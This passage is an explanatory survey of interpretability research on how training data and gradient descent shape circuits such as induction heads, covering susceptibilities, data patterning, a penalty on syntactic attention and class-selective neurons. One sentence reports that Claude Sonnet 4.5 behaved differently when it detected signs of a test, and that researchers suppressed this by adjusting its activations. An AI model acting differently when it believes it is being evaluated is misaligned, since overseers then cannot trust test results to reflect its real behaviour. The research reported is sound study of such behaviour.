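Lee and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as the main gap in their theory. A training run has one set of weights at a time, so it is never split between two phases. The sampler may not visit both phases either, because γ holds it near the checkpoint. In the toy network, the BIF matched leave-one-out best when this pull was strong. A very strong pull makes the samples spread almost equally in all directions, and the BIF then approaches a simple comparison of the two examples' gradients. The observed peaks may therefore come from gradients that change during learning, without any mixture of phases.

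The distribution also does not record which examples the model has already seen. Lee and colleagues answer that an unseen example has a weight of zero, so the BIF measures the effect of introducing it. The BIF is then well defined, but it still describes how a sampler responds. Under Adam or AdamW, the effect of an example also depends on what came shortly before it.

Methods that follow the training path can include the optimiser, but they become less accurate over many training steps. Wang, Song and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates designed for AdamW on small image classifiers. Over very short stretches of training, they ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates, but errors built up over longer stretches. For a circuit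 that takes thousands of steps to form, researchers would have to divide training into many short windows, and nobody has yet shown how to combine the scores from those windows reliably.

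## Can changing the data speed up, delay or replace a circuit?

Researchers who know which data produced a circuit should be able to predict how changing those data will affect it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* starts from one head and looks for the training text that produced it. Removing, repeating or imitating influential text changed when induction heads formed. Researchers at Timaeus instead measure how every head responds to every kind of text, then work backwards from those measurements to a change in the data.

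### How strongly a head responds to the data

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this response a susceptibility. The term comes from physics, where a material's magnetic susceptibility is how much its magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. In a neural network, a small change in the training data takes the place of the field. Suppose a fraction h of the original text, q, gives way to another kind of text, q′, such as legal opinions:

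q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The quantity that responds, φ, is the rise in the model's loss when one head's weights move away from the checkpoint and all the other weights stay fixed. Its average over nearby settings, ⟨φ⟩, is closely related to the head's local learning coefficient (LLC). The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

L is the loss on the original text, L′ is the loss on the new text, and nβ is the same sampler setting as in LLC estimates. The Bayesian influence function is the special case in which φ is the loss on a single test example. Researchers estimate susceptibilities the same way, by sampling around one checkpoint.

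Replacing L′ with the loss on a single token gives the susceptibility for that token. Suppose three equally likely settings of a head raise the average loss by 0, 1 and 2.

| Change in the token's loss | Susceptibility |
|---|---|
| Rises by 0, 3 and 6 | −4/3 |
| Stays the same | +2/3 |
| Falls by 0, 1 and 2 | +4/3 |

Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token (expression) and a positive value as a sign that it works against the token (suppression). But the value in the middle row is positive even though the head has no effect on that token, because the formula compares each token with the average. A positive value may therefore mean only that the head helps less with this token than with most others.

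### Finding the induction circuit in a table

Baker and colleagues used the two-layer, 3-million-parameter model from the LLC studies. They built a table for each layer, with a column for each of its eight heads and a row for each sampled token. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, such as code, patents and emails. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns in each table.

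A small invented table, with both layers together, shows how a circuit can appear in this analysis.

| Token | Previous-token head | Induction head | Other head A | Other head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a repeated pair | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Word ending | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Word start | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A pattern shared by all four heads, with responses of about 5, 5 and −10 to the three kinds of token, accounts for 98.7 percent of the variance. The circuit shows up only in the remaining 1.3 percent, a contrast in which the first two heads go down by 1 for repeated pairs and up by 1 for word endings, while the other two do the reverse.

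The real tables had a similar form. The first component, on which all the heads respond alike, explained 95.3 percent of the variance in the first layer and 99.1 percent in the second. The second component explained 1.8 and 0.4 percent. It contrasted word endings with induction patterns, which Baker and colleagues define as repeated pairs whose second token normally follows the first no more than 5 percent of the time. The two induction heads, the two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token were on one side of this component, and all the other heads were on the opposite side.

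The induction circuit also stood out on the second component in three more training runs. With eight heads in a layer, a random division into two groups would match a given division about once in 128 tries, so the result is unlikely to be chance. The method also needed no advance information about which tokens repeated. However, the researchers could recognise the component as the induction circuit only because earlier work had identified the heads. The third component seemed to involve closing brackets, but it matched the known bracket heads less clearly.

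### What a picture of the tokens can show

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the susceptibilities through training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They described each of 260,000 tokens by 16 numbers, one for each head in the model. They then reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, which is designed to keep near neighbours together, and coloured the tokens by type.

| Training step | What the picture looks like |
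|---|---|
| 900 | A long, thin shape with the token types mixed together |
| 9,000 | Word starts and word endings have moved towards opposite ends, and some spaces form a separate cluster |
| 17,500 | The shape is thicker, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
| 49,900 | The token types form clear bands, and a "fin" of spaces sticks out from the body |

The thickening coincides with the stage when the induction heads form. Wang and colleagues confirmed the thickening without UMAP by showing that the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

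The fin was new to Wang and colleagues. It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces and line breaks, and tokens further out along it tend to follow longer runs of these characters. They suggest that the model has learned to count the characters, perhaps using many heads, but they have not worked out how. Their tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens, so the fin might not appear with another tokenizer.

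The pictures from four training runs were very similar. Each kind of token ended up in roughly the same place, and every picture had a fin, although the heads that performed induction differed between runs. The cluster of spaces separated from the body midway through training in the first two runs but not in the other two. The researchers compared the pictures by eye and did not look for the cause of this difference.

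A two-dimensional UMAP plot can suggest that the model treats a group of tokens alike, because UMAP is designed to preserve near neighbours. UMAP distorts the distances between groups and how densely their tokens cluster, so the plot can't establish either. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and ignored any feature that did not appear every time. The fin appeared at every setting, but it is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which cover 98.4 percent of the variance, so whatever sets it apart is probably in the remaining 1.6 percent.

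Even if the fin is a real group of tokens, it shows only that the heads respond distinctively to long runs of spaces, which doesn't identify a circuit. Finding the components that count the spaces would take ablations or other tests.

### Working backwards from the table

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use the same kind of table to calculate a change in the data. They call this the dual of interpretability, because it starts from a desired structure and looks for the data that would produce it. It has four steps:

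1. Describe the model's structure by a list of numbers, μ, with one average ⟨φ⟩ for each head.
2. Use the table to predict how μ responds to a small change dh in the weight of each token: dμ = χ dh.
3. Choose the change in structure, dμ.
4. Find the smallest change in the data that would produce it: dh = χ⁺ dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which is used in place of an inverse when a table has no exact one. In the invented table, suppose we want to lower the numbers for the previous-token and induction heads by 1 and raise the other two by 1. The solution is to add 0.5 to the weight of repeated pairs and subtract 0.5 from the weight of word endings. The first two numbers then change by 4 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −1, and the other two by 6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = +1. Adding 0.5 to the weight of repeated pairs alone would raise the first two numbers by 2 and the other two by 3.

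If the desired change lies along one principal component, it can be made by reweighting the tokens by their scores on that component. Wang and Murfet therefore used the second component to target the induction circuit. They scored the tokens in about 4,000 steps' worth of training text, then trained new models for up to about 20,000 steps by repeating that text. The tokens with the most strongly negative scores were mostly induction patterns. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

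| Weight | Induction heads | Variance on the second component (one run each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed sooner, often three | 2.16% |

The extra weight also raised prefix-matching scores. The models with weight 1 predicted the original text best, so strengthening the circuit did not improve the model overall. With weight 0, the responses to several other kinds of token, including numbers and word endings, also changed.

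The result for weight 0 goes further than *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, where the models eventually recovered from losing the top samples. Those models could still learn from repetition in the rest of the text, whereas here the training loss left out the strongest induction tokens wherever they occurred. This supports the idea that the circuit comes from a kind of token found throughout the corpus. But the stage in which induction heads formed in the original run ended at about step 17,000, so a run that stops at step 20,000 is too short to show whether the circuit never forms or forms much later.

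The experiment is a weaker test of the calculation itself. Wang and Murfet applied only half of the solution, because they did not reduce the weight of word endings. They also used one table for both layers. Its second component partly separates the first layer from the second and isolates the circuit less cleanly. Lee and colleagues had already made induction heads form earlier with a simpler method, which gave repeated pairs extra weight and needed no table of heads. Wang and Murfet do not report comparing their method with a simple rule like this, or with extra weight on random tokens.

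They also changed the fins by editing the text by hand. When they shortened long runs of spaces, the spacing fin broke up. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a new bracket fin appeared. These results confirm that the shapes depend on patterns in the data, but none of the edits used the inverted table.

### Selecting one of two algorithms

Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two mechanisms a model learns when both fit the training data. They trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. For example, "(())" is correctly nested, but ")(" is not, even though it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The training set left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of each. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the order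 (Nested) or by comparing the two totals (Equal-Count). Only Nested classifies the omitted strings correctly.

Since both rules fit the data, the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best weight for each string is proportional to the gap between its susceptibilities in the two kinds of model. They measured 1,024 strings in 30 existing models and found two types with large gaps:

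- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in "(())))".
- "Almost equal" strings have two more of one parenthesis than the other, and closing parentheses are ahead for at least as much of the string as opening ones, as in "))(())".

The researchers made two new training sets. In one, they replaced about 37 percent of the incorrect strings with almost nested ones, and in the other, they replaced about two-thirds with almost equal ones. They then trained 100 models on each set, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

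| Training set | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Nested rises | Nested rose and Equal-Count hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Equal-Count rises | Both fell, Nested by much more | 0.497 |

When more of the strings were almost nested, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. When more were almost equal, the models shifted towards Nested, as intended, but not for the intended reason. Wang and Murfet point out that the gap between the two LLCs still moved in favour of Nested. They suggest that the data may have changed too much for a calculation that assumes small changes.

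A simpler explanation for both shifts may be that the added strings made one clue more useful than the other. An almost nested string is in the right order until the last two parentheses, so the totals are probably the easier clue that it is wrong. In an almost equal string, the totals are close and the order is often wrong for a long stretch, so order is the easier clue. Testing this against the LLC explanation would require strings for which the two explanations predict opposite results. Even if the simpler explanation is right, the susceptibilities were useful for finding the strings.

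### Suppressing a structure directly

Changing the data can affect many parts of a model at once, so it is hard to tell what any one structure contributes. In an earlier study, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) kept the data the same and intervened directly on a structure. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In ordinary training, some of its attention heads learn to attend to grammatically related words, such as "builds" and "nests" in "builds ugly nests". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Accuracy on a grammar test improved sharply soon afterwards.

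To control syntactic attention, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
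| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

The results suggest that syntactic attention helps grammatical ability develop, a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that it is necessary. Models without it still scored 17 points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, compared with the usual 24, and the researchers accept that a model can represent some of what it needs in other ways. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to related words for purposes other than grammar. Still, the experiment showed more than comparing finished models would have, because the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across ordinary runs.

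The penalty's effect depended heavily on when it was removed. With the penalty on, the loss fell suddenly at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model had found an alternative strategy. If they removed the penalty well before then, syntactic attention still formed, sometimes sooner and more strongly than usual. If they removed it well after, the usual sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened. Removing it during the change produced the worst models. One mechanism can therefore keep another from forming even after the original obstacle is gone. The small benefit of penalising syntactic attention for 3,000 steps was no longer significant in longer runs.

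### Does training respond as the theory predicts?

All of these experiments used new training runs with several random seeds, so they are good evidence that the interventions caused the changes in these small models. It is less certain that the Bayesian theory behind patterning explains those changes. Wang and Murfet call the match between gradient descent and Bayesian learning a hypothesis and count their results as further support for it.

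The parentheses task gives a reason for doubt. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the formula favours the simpler one by odds of n^d to 1, ignoring smaller terms, where n is the number of examples and d is the difference in LLC. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1, and a difference of 0.1 gives odds of 3.4 to 1. Yet with the original training set, some models learned one rule and some learned the other. Either the two LLCs were almost equal, or the starting weights and the order of the data often determined which rule a model learned. Predicting the share of models that learn each rule would be a stricter test than predicting the direction of the shift.

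For the induction circuit, the theory also predicts something different from what the experiment measured. The table describes how a finished model's heads would respond to slightly different data. It doesn't predict how quickly those heads would form in a new model, or whether they would form at all.

Wang and Murfet set the data weights before training and kept them constant. Extra weight applied too early can delay the circuit, as in Lee and colleagues' runs, so a constant weight may do harm at some steps. Wang and Murfet plan to measure susceptibilities and adjust the data during training, but they have not yet tried this.

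The computation required is an obstacle to doing this and to studying larger models. Scoring the text for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, and suggest training a second model to predict the scores. Baker and colleagues measured all 384 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at a single checkpoint for about $5,000, but they do not expect principal component analysis alone to find interesting structure in larger models, which learn more complex patterns. Researchers will need another way to find a circuit in the table before they can target it in such a model.

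## Is a circuit fully explained without an account of why gradient descent built it?

A researcher can work out how an induction head predicts the next token without knowing when the head formed or which text favoured it. Most work on circuits aims for explanations of this kind. Some researchers argue that these explanations are incomplete, and often unreliable, until someone has studied how the circuit formed. The disagreement is partly about the word "why", which can refer to the mechanism by which the model predicted "sings" or to how the model came to have an induction head.

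### The case for studying the finished model

If two networks have the same architecture and weights, they compute the same probabilities from the same text, and switching off the same head has the same effect in both. This is true even if one network was trained and somebody typed in the other's weights by hand. So once the weights are fixed, a network's history doesn't affect its output.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to a published defence of this view. They treat a network as a deterministic function and hold that the reason for a prediction lies in the network's internal mechanisms. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. For example, if a model's induction heads work by passing along the position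 of the earlier "kettle", an explanation based on a previous-token head would predict the right outputs but would not be faithful.

This standard doesn't refer to training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class knowledge of a model's training with knowledge of its track record, as an external reason to trust a prediction rather than an explanation of it. They don't argue that origins are unimportant, though, and they say the field should answer why a network generalises in a specific way.

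Other definitions also don't require an account of training to explain a network's output. *Mechanistic?* (2024) defines mechanistic interpretability, in its narrow technical sense, as the discovery of causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, how they affect one another, and how their organisation produces a phenomenon. If the phenomenon is an output, all the parts are in the finished network.

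*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also points out that one could write a whole language model as a single enormous formula, and that this would explain nothing about its behaviour in a particular context. This limits what the example of identical weights can prove, because even though the weights determine the output, people may still need other evidence to find the explanation in them.

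Barez and colleagues describe two research programmes that also judge success on the finished model. "Ambitious" interpretability, which they associate with Gao, aims to reverse-engineer the whole model and tests whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. "Pragmatic" interpretability, which they associate with Nanda and colleagues, holds that research can be useful without a full account of the mechanism. For example, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs of a test. They suppressed its awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, without fully explaining how that awareness worked.

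### The case for studying how it formed

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, published the essay *Interpretability Creationism* in The Gradient in 2023. The title is her name for methods that look only at the final model. She mainly argues that a researcher can find a pattern that looks meaningful, run a causal test, and still be wrong about what the pattern does. An ablation can put a model into a state unlike any that occurred in training, and the model may then behave erratically whether or not the altered part matters. Tests on single units can also miss interactions between them.

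Saphra suggests several possible histories for a pattern like this. It may have lost its original use, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had a use. It may exist only because something else developed earlier, as complex eyes required light-sensitive cells. Or it may have weakened because a competing structure took over its function.

One of Saphra's own projects shows how checkpoints can change an interpretation. Text classifiers trained with different random seeds had fallen into clusters that generalised differently. The researchers suspected that training had trapped them in separate regions of the loss landscape, but the models in one cluster might instead have been learning more slowly and heading toward the other. Over successive checkpoints, the models most central to each cluster became more strongly connected to it, although some others moved to the better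 cluster. The final models alone could not have ruled out slower learning.

Despite its title, the essay proposes only that researchers repeat an analysis at several checkpoints. It accepts that causal claims still require interventions and that some simple claims need no training record. Saphra put the point more strongly in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), arguing that people who don't understand a model's origins don't "understand why anything works". In the same interview, Saphra says that one might expect a structure and the function it supports to arise together. The clamping experiments show how this timing can mislead, since an easily learned part can seem to appear suddenly just because it depends on other parts.

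*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, 2026) sets a standard for understanding a model's origins. Researchers should be able to *predict* a property of a model before training ends, *intervene* when training is going wrong, and *design* a procedure that reliably produces the properties they want. Research on induction heads offers early examples of each. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for when the heads form, Lee and colleagues sped up their formation by changing the weight of repeated tokens during training, and Wang and Murfet chose data to strengthen or suppress them.

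By this standard, success at these tasks does not prove understanding. Biderman and colleagues note that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying enough of them, without knowing why either works. The formula for induction heads is one such curve.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that two networks can do equally well on their training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on new data. In the parentheses task in *Patterning*, for example, a network can learn to check the order of the parentheses or to compare the totals. Taken alone, this is an argument for looking inside the finished model, which would show which method it had learned.

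Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for studying training because developers use it to try to make models behave as intended. Developers do this mainly by choosing training data, including examples of good answers and human preferences between answers. The data shape the model's internal structure, which then determines its behaviour. The researchers use the free-energy formula to argue that good data might not be enough. If the intended solution is complex and a simpler, unsafe one has only a slightly higher loss, training might favour the unsafe one for a time. This argument depends on gradient descent behaving like Bayesian learning, which they present as a hypothesis.

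### Objections to a science of training

Biderman and colleagues answer several objections, mostly about whether a theory of training is possible or worth the effort. Someone could accept every objection and still agree that a circuit's origin is part of its full explanation.

One objection is that AI doesn't need deeper theory as long as experiments, benchmarks and later fixes keep improving it. The reply is that such fixes solve particular problems but don't help anyone anticipate the next failure. When the image generator DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the bias in the model.

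Developers routinely predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, and sciences such as genetics and thermodynamics deal successfully with random processes. These partial theories are a good reply to sceptics who say that networks are too complex, or training too random, for a useful theory. They give less reason to expect a theory of individual circuits, because loss averages over everything a model has learned.

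Some argue on safety grounds that deployed models need protection now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but blame recurring failures, such as prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, on the habit of patching models after training. Their examples show that patches are fragile, but not that understanding circuit formation would have prevented the failures.

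There is some evidence that changes to pretraining last longer. Barez and colleagues report that the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data still resisted learning about biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues achieved this by leaving out documents on the subject, which doesn't require a theory of how circuits form.

Others expect AI systems to take over the research, in which case people might not need to understand the results. Biderman and colleagues reply that handing over the research would produce better models faster but wouldn't explain how those models fail.

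### How a trait works and why it exists

Saphra's comparison comes from the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who wrote that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. Biologists have long separated the two meanings of "why" that cause confusion here. In 1961, Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler had started to migrate on a particular night in late summer. One answer is that shorter days and a cold wind set off a response in the bird's body. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so evolution had favoured birds that left. Mayr called these the proximate and ultimate causes, and neither replaces the other.

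Two years later, Niko Tinbergen divided the study of behaviour into four questions: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it helps the animal survive, and how it evolved. For an induction head, the mechanism is the matching and copying, its development is the sequence of changes during training, and its benefit is lower loss on repeated text. The question of how it evolved has no separate counterpart.

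Philosophers have a related dispute about the word "function". Larry Wright argued in 1973 that a part has a function if it is there because of what it does. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only pumping is the function. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole system, regardless of how the part got there.

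The two accounts differ on the network whose weights somebody typed in by hand. If the person chose the numbers at random and produced an induction head by luck, the head has the function of copying on Cummins's account and no function on Wright's. The accounts can also differ on trained networks. Suppose a network with the toy loss ½(1 − ab)² starts with a at 1, by chance, and b at 0.01. Training ends with a at about 1.27 and b at about 0.79. Both parts are equally necessary to the finished circuit, so both have a function in it on Cummins's account. Wright's account fits b much better than a, since b grew from almost nothing because it lowered the loss, while a was mostly there already.

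Most circuit research uses "function" in Cummins's sense, since ablation measures what a part contributes now. The claim that a head exists *in order to* perform induction uses Wright's sense, and ablating the finished model can't support it.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Saphra acknowledges in The Gradient that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Several of the differences affect what a history can explain.

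Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, whereas training changes a single set of weights. Mutations also arise regardless of whether they help, while each training step follows the slope of the loss, so a circuit doesn't have to appear by chance before training can strengthen it. In Muşat and colleagues' task, for example, copying grew first because passing on an average of the context already helped a little.

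That case also shows that a part's original benefit can differ from its present one. Copying began as a way to use the average and later delivered one matched token. Similarly, feathers probably helped animals keep warm before any of them flew.

Kendiukhov compares training to the growth of an embryo, while Saphra compares it to evolution. The comparisons conflict because an embryo grows under the control of genes that selection has already shaped. A network starts with random weights and has no inherited plan for an induction head. The same updates build the circuit and determine whether it lasts, so Mayr's distinction between causes in an individual's body and causes in its species' past doesn't clearly apply to training.

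Weight decay may also remove vestigial structures, because it keeps shrinking any weight that the gradient doesn't maintain. This happened to the memorised solution in the modular-addition network. A leftover structure that survives a long run with weight decay may therefore still have some use, or share weights with something useful.

Researchers who study training have a large advantage over evolutionary biologists because they know exactly what quantity training minimises and can rerun the process with one thing changed. This means they can test explanations of why a circuit formed.

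### Class-selective neurons

Saphra and Biderman and colleagues both support their case with class-selective neurons in image classifiers. These neurons respond much more to one class of image, such as cats, than to others. They seem easy to interpret, because a neuron that responds to cats looks like a cat detector. Researchers measure selectivity with an index:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

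Here μ_max is the neuron's average response to the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.8.

Ablation studies of finished networks disagreed about whether these neurons mattered. Some found that removing them did little harm, while others found that removing many at once did more. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons at all, because it removes them from a network that has already learned to work with them. They instead trained networks with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded selectivity, using 20 random seeds for each setting.

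| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 points |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, and in ResNet18 a strong reward cut accuracy to about 25 percent. In the networks penalised for selectivity, it also fell in combinations of neurons, so it had not simply shifted there.

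This did not explain why networks learn selective neurons that they don't need. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger classifier, ResNet-50, through 90 passes over the ImageNet pictures. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few passes, but not to zero. Removing the most selective neurons from these layers did more damage early in training than later.

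They then applied a strong penalty to selectivity in the early and middle layers. Accuracy suffered throughout training when the penalty began at the start, but was about as high as usual when it began after one or more passes through the training data. They concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a brief period when they were important.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective neurons began as a crude shortcut. Early in training, the first and last layers represented images in similar ways, which suggests that the network was behaving almost like a single linear layer. Later layers could then use class information directly from earlier ones. This is speculation, and the researchers say they don't know how early selectivity helps the network learn.

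The penalty itself may explain some of the early damage. An untrained network guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of about ln 1,000 = 6.9. The strong penalty was 20 times the average selectivity, so an average of 0.35, as in ResNet18, would add 7. At the start, reducing selectivity might therefore have lowered the total loss as much as learning to classify. A penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference, even when applied from the beginning. When the researchers removed the strong penalty after the first few passes, the network recovered over more than 20 further passes.

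The experiments support a narrower claim than Biderman and colleagues' summary, which says that selective neurons damaged performance and that their history explained this. Reducing selectivity improved accuracy in ResNet18, but not in ResNet20 or ResNet-50. Selectivity left over from early training also need not do harm, and suppressing it late in ResNet-50's training made little difference, so the early peak doesn't explain why ResNet18 did better with less selectivity. In the last layers of ResNet-50, selectivity stayed high and removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones, as expected so close to the output.

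The case does show that a pattern can be easy to interpret and mostly unnecessary, but tests of the finished network had already suggested this. In the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, removing the most selective neurons did less damage than removing random ones. People who thought these neurons were important detectors had judged them by how they looked. Retraining showed that the networks needed little selectivity to learn, and the checkpoints suggested why they developed it.

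### What history added for circuits

Ablating Pythia's former induction heads at the end of training was enough to show that the model no longer used them, but learning that they had once been part of the circuit required their training history. In OLMoE, training history also helped Xu choose what to test. One head had once been a strong induction head, and Xu found that the model still relied on it. Ablating every head in the finished model could have revealed this too, but ablating only the heads that passed the induction test would have missed it.

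Even a detailed description of the finished circuit for modular addition gave no reason to expect ungrokking, in which a network goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller dataset. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking without a record of how any particular network had learned. They needed to know how large the weights in each circuit must be to produce the same logits, and which circuits the training rule favours, so the explanation came more from a theory of training than from the history of one run.

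A circuit's training history can include details that don't explain why the circuit exists. The most influential samples help explain when induction heads formed in the original Pythia runs, but not why the models have them, since models trained without those samples also formed induction heads, though later.

### Which questions need history

These cases suggest separating the record of one training run from general knowledge of how training works.

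| Question about an induction head | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does it raise the probability of "sings"? | The finished weights and activations |
| Does the model still rely on it? | Ablation of the finished model |
| Why did this head take the role and not its neighbour? | The starting weights and the record of this run |
| Will a new run produce induction heads? | Repeated runs, or a tested theory of training |
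| What change to the data would prevent them? | Retraining, or a tested theory of training |
| Would further training weaken this one? | The present weights, the coming data and the training rule |

In principle, a circuit's mechanism can therefore be fully explained without its training history. But nobody has such an explanation for a large language model, and training checkpoints can help researchers choose between incomplete ones. Explaining why the circuit exists does require knowing about training, but a list of everything that happened in one run would be a poor explanation.

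Whether the details of one training run matter or distract depends on the question. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who average over random seeds treat the differences between runs as noise. That is reasonable for finding out whether an induction circuit will form again, since it forms in run after run, though in different heads. But averaging would discard the information needed to explain why the circuit formed in a particular head.

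Answering the question about further training doesn't require knowing a network's history. Each update depends on the current weights, the next batch of data and a few running averages that the optimiser stores. Two networks for which all of these are the same will change in the same way, however they reached that state. Biderman and colleagues begin their paper with a thrown tennis ball, whose path one can predict from its present motion and the laws of physics, without knowing who threw it. The example supports their call for a theory of how models change, but it also shows that such a theory doesn't need a record of the past.
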